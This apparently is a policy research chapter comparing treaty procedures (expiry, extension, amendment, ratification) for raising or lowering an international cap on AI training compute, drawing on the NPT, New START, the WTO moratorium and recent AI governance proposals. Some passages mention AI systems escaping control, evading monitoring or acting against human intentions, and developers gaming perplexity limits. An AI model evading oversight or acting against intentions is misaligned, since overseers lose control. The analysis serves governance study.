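The conference considered three proposals when it met in New York in April and May 1995. Canada gathered support for an indefinite extension from more than the 90 states needed for a majority. Mexico wanted to tie an indefinite extension to progress on disarmament. Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for repeated 25-year periods, which would have given states without nuclear weapons a regular occasion to press for disarmament.

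Although a majority was enough, the parties wanted consensus on so important a decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, avoided a vote through the draft in the United Nations' *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which based the extension on the fact that a majority supported it. A government could accept that fact without saying that it supported a permanent treaty.

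The parties adopted the decision on 11 May 1995. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, records that 174 of the 179 parties took part. The treaty also became permanent for the five that did not take part.

Supporters of the extension had made several concessions to win over doubtful states:

- The extension came in a package with two other decisions, one for stronger reviews of the treaty and one setting out goals for disarmament, including a nuclear test ban by 1996.
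- The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Arab states wanted.
- The nuclear-armed parties had given new assurances in April that they would not use nuclear weapons against states without them, according to the Acronym Institute.
- The United States had dropped its demand for an easy way out of the test ban after ten years.

These concessions show how much bargaining power an approaching deadline can give states whose votes others want. But the bargain was uneven because the extension was legally binding and permanent, while the package's other promises were only political. States adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. States that had given up a future expiry date could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse.

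The 1995 decision is good evidence that a majority can extend a restriction for every party without ratification. It is weaker evidence of how states behave when outvoted, since nobody forced a vote and the decision only continued the parties' existing duties. The conference also never had to resolve what would happen in a deadlock, which Article X(2) doesn't specify. Both options in the article kept the treaty in force, which suggests that it would have continued.

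### New START's two deadlines

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Article XIV set a term of ten years and let the parties extend it by "no more than five years" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). Either party could let the treaty expire by refusing to extend it.

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Late in 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia froze its warhead numbers and accepted new checks, but Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed to the full five years. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* dates the agreement to 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. The extension needed no new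 Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty.

The parties had no such option in 2026. Article XIV is usually read as allowing only one extension, so keeping the limits legally binding would have taken a new agreement. In the United States, that agreement would normally have needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Relations were also much worse. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the data that the treaty required, and the United States then stopped sending its own.

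In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's main limits for a year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better one, and US officials wanted future limits to include China and to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons.

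Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Informal restraint can therefore continue after a legal limit ends, but either side can drop it at any time. By late September 2026, talks on a replacement had not begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

Supporters of sunset clauses often expect a deadline to make states negotiate a better agreement. New START's 2021 deadline brought a quick decision, when a new president wanted the treaty and the parties could extend it unchanged. Its 2026 deadline produced no agreement, because the treaty could not be extended again and the two sides disagreed about what should replace it.

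### A trade moratorium that expired although most members wanted it

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. The moratorium was temporary, and members renewed it by consensus at their ministerial conferences, usually every two years. It was a political commitment that the WTO's dispute system could not enforce, so its expiry is only loosely comparable to the end of a treaty duty. But it shows how a restriction can lapse when renewing it requires everyone's agreement.

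*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes two early lapses in the moratorium, after conferences collapsed in 1999 and 2003. Members had not disagreed about the moratorium itself, and they restored it in 2001 and 2004. As digital trade grew, some developing countries became more concerned about lost tax revenue, and in 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. Members renewed the moratorium in the last days of that year's conference, but for the first time they set an expiry date, 31 March 2024, unless they extended it again. In 2024 they extended it to a final date of 31 March 2026, or the next conference if that came earlier, and did not mention renewal.

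The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had wanted a permanent moratorium but reduced its request to an extension of nearly five years, until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. According to the US government trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 of the WTO's 166 members accepted the longer extension, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. The moratorium expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

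Supporters and opponents of the US proposal disagreed about how long to extend the moratorium, but neither side proposed ending it. It expired because that was the default without an agreement. If the default had been another two years on the same terms, the moratorium would have continued.

Supporters have since tried to restore the moratorium in smaller groups. At the conference, 67 members agreed to bring into effect among themselves a separate agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans these duties. Another 23 promised not to charge them on one another's transmissions from 8 May. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. Yet the WTO's General Council took no decision on the lapsed moratorium in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Other members are also blocking formal WTO status for the 67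 members' agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

Smaller groups can preserve less of a training halt than of a trade commitment. If the halt expired and 67 states renewed it among themselves, their promise would not stop a large run in a state outside the group. (This is an inference.)

### Finke's five-year proposal for AI

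Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies a fixed term to a cap on training computation. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China have signed and that some other states can still train fairly capable models. It borrows its method of limiting AI from an open-ended draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but adds an end date:

1. The cap applies for five years.
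2. At the start, the parties create an organisation to draft the conditions for relaxing it. These must address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
3. The parties decide whether to accept the conditions. Meeting them then allows the cap to rise in steps.
4. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may agree to extend the arrangement for two more years or to end it.
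5. A party may withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

Finke argues that nobody yet knows how to specify the conditions under which large training runs would be safe, so the parties should impose the cap first and work out those conditions while it applies. The Vienna Convention on ozone is a partial model. Its parties agreed in 1985 to study the problem and set limits two years later, but Finke would set limits first because AI develops much faster.

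None of the eight cases Finke surveyed, which include New START's predecessor and the NPT, lists conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. A training treaty with such a list would therefore be a new kind of agreement, and the parties might need most of the five years to write it.

The fourth step is the weak point because the extension also needs agreement. Finke does not specify what happens if the parties can agree neither to extend nor to end the arrangement. Since the agreement "should end after 5 years", it would presumably expire. A party that wanted to resume training would then have a reason to reject every set of conditions, however reasonable, and wait for the agreement to expire.

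Under an open-ended cap, a party that never wanted to resume would have the same incentive, because it could keep the cap in place by rejecting every condition. Neither default makes both sides want to agree, so the choice depends partly on whether resuming too early would be worse than waiting too long.

Finke suggests that agreement among a named subset of the parties could be enough for an extension if unanimity seems unlikely. NATO has 32 members, so with China the agreement would have 33 parties. If each independently had a 97 percent chance of accepting an extension, the chance that all would accept is 0.97^33, or about 37 percent. Governments don't decide independently, but the calculation shows that a unanimous renewal could easily fail even among states that mostly support it.

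| Default | Example | Who has to win | Result of a deadlock | What a deadlock does to a 10^24 cap (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction continues until the parties end it | Whaling halt | Those who want to resume | Restriction continues | Cap stays |
| Restriction ends unless the parties extend it | New START in 2021, WTO moratorium, Finke's proposal on its natural reading | Those who want to continue | Restriction ends for everyone | Cap disappears |
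| A conference chooses how long the restriction continues | NPT in 1995 | Supporters of each option | Unclear, but the wording favours continuing | Parties dispute whether the cap still applies |
| Relaxation ends unless the parties renew it | Sanctions relief for Iran after a notice, methyl bromide exemptions | Those who want to keep the relaxation | Old restriction returns | A temporary cap of 10^25 falls back to 10^24 |

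The withdrawal clause weakens the five-year term, because a party that judges its circumstances extraordinary can leave on four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. If a state outside the agreement began building one large enough to catch up, the parties would need to be free to respond before construction finished. The fastest such project so far took about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had notice periods of that length or shorter.

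A four-month notice period may suit the state that leaves, but gives the others little time to react. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre, so a party that had not prepared could not catch up before the notice period ended. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

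### Stockpiling before expiry

Finke recognises that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend its last years preparing for larger runs. Japan did something similar under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. The treaty was due to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. While the treaty still applied, its navy designed the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. It began building the ship in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended.

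The United States also prepared for the end of New START. To comply with the treaty, it had disabled four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening them after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the expiry date. Both countries kept warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each could nearly double its deployed arsenal if it loaded every available weapon, although it considers this highly unlikely.

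New START's negotiators had tried to limit such preparations. They capped deployed missile launchers and bombers at 700, and the total, including those not deployed, at 800. The second cap kept either side from holding hundreds of spare launchers ready for use. But the treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and loading them would be the fastest way to expand.

A cap on the size of a training run has a similar gap, because it doesn't limit how many chips a developer owns. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips took 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If a developer had 500,000 of the same chips when the cap expired, and could use them all on one run, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 in about six days. Other governments might learn of the run only after it had finished.

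Loading warheads onto submarines would take many months, because each vessel has to return to port. Developers could move much faster, since many of the chips that serve existing models to customers can also train new ones. They would not need to leave chips idle while they waited. A treaty with an expiry date would therefore need limits on large concentrations of chips, or a rule that the cap rises in steps after expiry instead of disappearing in a day. (These are inferences.)

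Developers could still stockpile chips under an open-ended cap, but doing so would be a riskier investment. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and without an expiry date a developer could not know when it would be allowed to use them for a larger run. With a fixed date, it could plan when to buy. Developers would stockpile less if they expected the parties to extend the cap.

### Lobbying before the vote

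Companies and governments also know from an expiry date when to press their case. Finke expects outside groups to focus their efforts on the renewal decision. The trade moratorium had this problem for years. Jose describes each renewal as a "recurring point of leverage", because members could withhold their consent to win concessions in an unrelated negotiation.

A deadline can also help those who want more restrictions, as it did in 1995, when states without nuclear weapons obtained promises of disarmament. The voting rule made a large difference. Supporters of extending the NPT already had a majority, so they could offer concessions to broaden their support without depending on any one state. Brazil and Türkiye could hold out at the end of the trade moratorium talks because extending it required every member's agreement.

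By inference, if extending a training cap required consensus, a developer that wanted the cap to expire would need to persuade only one government to object, perhaps one that had little fear of AI and wanted a new data centre. If the cap were open-ended and ending it required a three-quarters vote, the developer would have to persuade most of the parties.

Holding the renewal vote a year before expiry would leave time for a second attempt if the first failed, which the Yaoundé conference did not have. But after a failed vote, developers would know that the cap was likely to end and would have a year to buy chips. Limits on stockpiling would therefore have to apply before the vote.

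## Which procedure suits raising an AI training limit

A treaty on AI training would need a rule for changing its cap, even if the cap had an expiry date. No such treaty exists, so we have to infer how a procedure would work for AI, using draft texts and treaties on other subjects.

### The rules for change in a full draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for stopping the race to build AI much smarter than people. Their draft has three limits:

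- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

Two bodies would manage these limits. The Coalition Technical Body employs the experts, under a Director-General. The Executive Council supervises it and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The draft offers four ways to permit a larger run:

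1. **Ordinary change.** The technical body may change the limits, but either Council member can veto the change.
2. **Emergency change.** If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change a limit at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
3. **Special permission.** The technical body may allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as work on medical technology. Either Council member can veto this too.
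4. **Amendment.** The Council sends a proposed amendment to all parties with its reasons. The amendment takes effect once the Council members agree.

An amendment would apparently bind every party, because the draft lets parties other than the United States and China recommend changes but gives them no vote and no opt-out. The United States and China would each have a hard veto, while every other party would have less say than an outvoted party to the Montreal Protocol.

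The treaty would last indefinitely. A review conference open to all parties would meet every three years but could not change a limit. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. This would make leaving much harder than leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues argue that their draft would withstand short-term pressure to relax the limits, because the Council has to agree. That protection depends on the two governments whose companies would gain most from a higher cap. If both wanted to resume training in the same year, no other state could stop them.

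The text also leaves unclear whether an ordinary change takes effect if the Council does nothing. Article XIV lets the technical body make changes "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", so inaction would let the change through. But under the commentary on the same article, relaxing a threshold needs the Council's consensus, in which case inaction would block it.

The emergency power is not explicitly restricted to lowering limits either, so the Director-General could use it to raise one, for instance by arguing that a large run in a state outside the treaty left no time to wait. With 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days, so a developer could finish one before the 30 days ended. Restricting the power to lowering limits would prevent this.

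### What other proposals provide

Other proposals agree that the limit will have to change but say less about who would change it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) predicts that better training methods will make any fixed threshold out of date. It proposes convening an expert panel regularly and letting regulators revise the threshold quickly. The panel would use broad tests of ability and could adjust the threshold if a new model matched the previous best with less computation. The paper's discussion of thresholds does not specify how states would vote on the panel's advice, or whether a new threshold would bind a state that disagreed.

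*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues and concludes that governments must lower the threshold if it becomes possible to train dangerous models below it. Its list of the regime's key elements includes monitoring chips and restricting research, but no procedure for changing the threshold. Finke's five-year proposal sets conditions for raising the cap in steps, but has no rule for a deadlock.

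*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, but only on verification and enforcement. It treats the institutions that run an agreement as a separate subject, so the comparison does not show how many of the eight contain amendment rules.

### The EU's delegated threshold

The EU already has a procedure for changing a threshold set in FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, which does not need full approval by the European Parliament.

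During the three to six months allowed for objections, the Parliament can stop the change by a majority of all its members, and the Council of the EU can stop it by a qualified majority. Either can also revoke the Commission's power altogether.

This is tacit acceptance with a collective block and no individual opt-out. Under the Act, the Commission can also classify a particular model as posing systemic risk even if its training stayed below the threshold, so raising the threshold does not exempt every model below it. A training treaty could include a similar power to stop a particular run below the cap.

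The EU procedure is only a partial model for a treaty, because member states already accept majority decisions on many subjects and have a common court to enforce them. In addition, the EU threshold triggers extra duties for developers, whereas a training cap would forbid training runs above it.

### The company proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits on their models, based partly on *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of data. A lower figure means better prediction. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes a passage from the proposal, under which developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached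 a concrete milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, developed the idea of limiting how far AI can surpass people in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the statement doesn't specify a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for a breach.

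A limit that loosens when developers meet a condition may need no vote, but someone has to decide whether they have met it. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limit would restrain only companies that were already cautious. OpenAI argues for common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which resembles the argument for an interdependent obligation. It reports that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

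Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that pretraining results alone make a poor limit. Those results leave out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, says that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A limit on pretraining would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

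Kaplan also argued that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may make AI more likely to act against human intentions. Kaplan would also track a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could manipulate perplexity, but think a limit on it would still do some good alongside other measures.

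A FLOP cap avoids part of this problem, because Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training. But it doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that, for this reason, perplexity is a better guide than computation alone. Parties may therefore want to replace or supplement the FLOP measure. This could free developers from the old limit without raising the cap, so it should follow a procedure at least as strict as the one for raising the cap.

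### The case for a binding decision

The argument for letting a treaty body raise the cap for everyone, as the Montreal parties can do with an adjustment, has four premises:

1. All parties need the same cap at the same time.
2. Evidence about what is safe changes faster than states can ratify amendments.
3. Each party restrains itself because the others do.
4. Each party consented to the procedure when it joined.

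The argument for a shared cap is stronger for AI than it was for ozone. The Montreal Protocol could give developing countries later deadlines because the damage depended on the world's total emissions. One dangerous AI model trained under a looser national cap could harm everyone, even if total training worldwide were small. A binding decision also avoids the weakness of letting states opt out of a relaxation.

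Fast-changing evidence is mostly a reason to lower the cap quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In just over two years at a factor of 3, or less than seven months at a factor of 60, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^25 FLOP achieves today. An unchanged cap therefore permits more capable models over time, unless limits on research slow this progress.

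Evidence that a higher cap is safe would probably build up more slowly. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and for broad agreement that the methods work. After such a wait, a procedure that saved six months would matter little. It would matter more if a state outside the treaty were catching up, or if the parties had lowered the cap because of a false alarm.

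Interdependence is a reason to give every party the same starting date, but not to use majority voting, because a unanimous decision can also bind everyone on one date. The claim that parties consented in advance is weak for a relaxation, as it was for ozone, unless the original treaty says that the cap may rise, how far, and under what conditions.

Critics can also object that great powers will not accept being outvoted. The history of environmental treaties with unequal members supports this objection, and Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China vetoes for this reason. Decisions can still be binding when some members hold vetoes, but each additional veto makes agreement less likely. If each Council member independently had an 80 percent chance of accepting a sound change, two members would both accept it 64 percent of the time, five would all accept it 33 percent of the time,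 and ten only 11 percent. Those odds may be tolerable when the parties are considering a higher cap, but they are dangerous when the parties need to lower one.

Consensus takes away only part of the gain in speed. The Montreal parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, and they still get most of that gain by skipping ratification. Consensus can make the talks before adoption much longer, and it lets a reluctant state demand something in return. When the decision is to relax a limit, the state may demand something useful, such as more inspections.

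The most serious objection is that the parties may not be able to undo a mistake. Barnett classes training a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. People can also copy the model's files, so no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

Suppose a higher cap has a 2 percent chance of leading to a disaster, and another year of study would reveal the danger half the time. Waiting a year then removes 1 percentage point of risk, which is worthwhile if the harm from the disaster would be more than 100 times the benefits lost by waiting. A disaster on the scale that Scher and colleagues fear would clearly exceed that threshold.

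The calculation leaves out any danger from waiting itself. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of ending the agreement against the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence anyway. Raising the cap quickly could then reduce the danger. That is a reason to keep a fast procedure in reserve while using a slower one normally.

### The case for tacit acceptance

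Most parties to a training treaty would have no company able to train a model as large as a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow. Their governments might have no strong view on the cap and no time to pass a law. Tacit acceptance lets the limit change without requiring them to act. It also gives legislatures and outside experts several months to examine a proposal, which a decision with immediate effect does not. Letting a group of parties block an increase would protect cautious states better than letting each state opt out. If the treaty let any 20 of its 60 parties block an increase, they could do so without the United States or China.

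Tacit acceptance is poorly suited to raising the cap, though, because a government that has not studied the proposal helps to remove a safeguard by staying silent. Objecting is also a public act that a powerful state can punish, as some governments feared in the shipping dispute. A small state that depended on American or Chinese chips might say nothing even if it thought the increase unsafe.

These problems are smaller when the parties lower the cap. Silence then helps add a safeguard, and a state that wants to keep training has a strong reason to speak up. So a procedure that works well for tightening a limit can work poorly for relaxing it. If drafters used it for both, they would need at least to rule out individual opt-outs and set a low enough threshold for blocking an increase.

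### The case for ratification

Requiring ratification keeps the existing cap in place by default. Governments have to want the increase enough to put it through their own procedures, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it. This suits a decision that might be irreversible and would put at risk people who have no seat at a treaty meeting. The delay also gives researchers time to find faults in the safeguards, and it is less of a drawback where domestic law would have to change first anyway.

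How long ratification takes has little to do with whether a higher cap is safe. States without large AI developers could be as indifferent to the increase as most governments have been to the carbon dioxide export amendment. In the United States, opposition from 34 of the 100 senators could block an increase that every expert considered safe.

A long delay could also lead states to leave the treaty. If the United States and China both concluded that larger training runs were safe, they might withdraw together rather than wait years for other parliaments to ratify the change. The other states would then lose the inspections along with the cap.

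Drafters can reduce these problems by choosing whose ratification counts. They could require ratification by the United States, China and half of the states that were parties at adoption, and then make the new cap binding on every party. Fixing the number of ratifications needed at adoption would avoid the confusion that arose over the Basel Ban. Binding every party would stop one holdout from claiming that the others must still comply with the old cap.

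### One increase under eleven timetables

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a technical body proposes raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and that nobody vetoes or blocks the change. Where a treaty requires a meeting, the parties adopt the change on 1 September, and the official notice goes out on 1 October. The dates below are calculated from the time limits in existing procedures or the pace of past ratifications.

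| Model | Main steps | Higher cap starts | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft, emergency change | Director-General acts at once | 1 March 2028; ends 31 March unless the Council approves | All |
| Scher draft, ordinary change | Council takes one month (assumed) | 1 April 2028 | All |
| EU delegated act | Three months to object, or six if extended | 1 June or 1 September 2028 | All |
| Aviation standards | Three months after notice | 1 January 2029 | All, but each may notify a difference |
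| Montreal adjustment | Six months after notice | 1 April 2029 | All |
| Chemical weapons schedules | 60 days, then 90, 90 and 180, with no meeting | 25 April 2029 | All |
| Health regulations | Twelve months after notice | 1 October 2029 | All except those that reject it |
| MARPOL annexes | Ten months after adoption, then six | 1 January 2030 | All except those that decline it |
| Ratification at the Kigali Amendment's pace | About 26 months after adoption | November 2030 | Those that ratify |
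| Ratification at the Doha Amendment's pace | About eight years after adoption | September 2036 | Those that ratify |
| Ratification at the pace of the carbon dioxide export amendment | More than 17 years after adoption | After September 2045 | Those that ratify |

The procedures with fixed waiting periods differ only modestly in length. The Montreal and MARPOL models are nine months apart, and drafters could remove that gap by choosing other periods. The larger difference is between these procedures and ratification, whose end date nobody can know in advance. The table also leaves out the time national legislatures may need and any failed attempts to reach agreement.

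The evidence behind the proposal would become outdated in the meantime. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP on 1 April 2029 would be equivalent to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at March 2028 efficiency, and a run of the same size in January 2030 would be equivalent to about 7.5 × 10^25. A safety assessment from early 2028 would then cover much weaker models than the new cap allowed. A slow procedure is therefore safer only if the experts repeat their assessment shortly before the cap rises and can stop the increase if the result is bad.

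### A quick route down and a slow route up

The cases for the three procedures point in different directions for raising and lowering the cap, so a treaty could use a different route for each. CITES does this in part, through its stricter criteria for loosening controls. A training treaty could go further:

1. The ratified text sets a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP and outer bounds of 10^23 and 10^25.
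2. The technical body can lower the cap within those bounds at once. The parties then decide whether the lower cap should last.
3. Raising the cap within the bounds takes a finding that named safeguards exist and the votes of two thirds of the parties, including the United States and China. It also takes a six-month wait and a repeated safety assessment.
4. Going beyond either bound requires a ratified amendment, which binds every party once enough have ratified it.

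A lower cap has to take effect immediately because permitted runs can be short. With 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes less than six days. A developer with 30 days' notice of a lower cap could finish five more runs. The treaty would also need to specify whether a run already under way must stop.

The hardest choice is how an emergency reduction should end. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it, so either could restore the old cap by doing nothing. If the reduction instead lasted until both agreed to end it, either could hold the other to the lower cap indefinitely, as happened with the sanctions on Iraq. A reduction that lasted six months and then needed approval to continue would give investigators more time without creating a permanent restriction. The United States and China would still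 have to accept six months under a limit set by an international official, and they might refuse.

A slow procedure for raising the limit can also make it harder to lower, because a government that expects a reduction to take years to reverse may oppose even a sensible one. The whaling halt shows that this fear can be reasonable. An expiry date on emergency reductions would help, as would a promise to vote on restoring the old limit once the investigation ended.

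Governments would also try to use the easier procedure for changes that belong under the slower one. They could change the rules for counting FLOP, or use the special permissions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allow runs above 10^24 FLOP without changing the general limit. A split design would therefore need to classify each change by its effect and send any change that allowed larger runs through the slower procedure. Someone would have to rule on doubtful cases, as the cannabis vote showed.

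The lower bound is there because small clusters would go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, from monitoring. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days for one of 10^23. Lowering the cap to 10^23 would let people break it on unmonitored clusters, unless the parties also reduced the permitted cluster size. The emergency power should therefore cover cluster sizes as well as the cap, as it does in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten warn, however, that small sites are hard to find, because satellites can reliably detect facilities with roughly 10,000 H100 chips or more but might miss smaller ones.

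An upper bound would answer part of the objection about consent. A legislature that ratified the treaty would know that no vote could raise the cap above 10^25 FLOP unless its country had another chance to ratify or refuse. Great powers might also find a limited delegation easier to accept than an open-ended one.

But a bound in FLOP would not hold the risk constant. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the 10^25 FLOP ceiling after three years would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Legislators who had approved the range would have allowed models far more capable than any they had considered. The power to raise the cap could therefore lapse at each three-yearly review unless the parties renewed it. If they failed to agree, the existing cap would stay in force, but they could no longer use the quick procedure to raise it.
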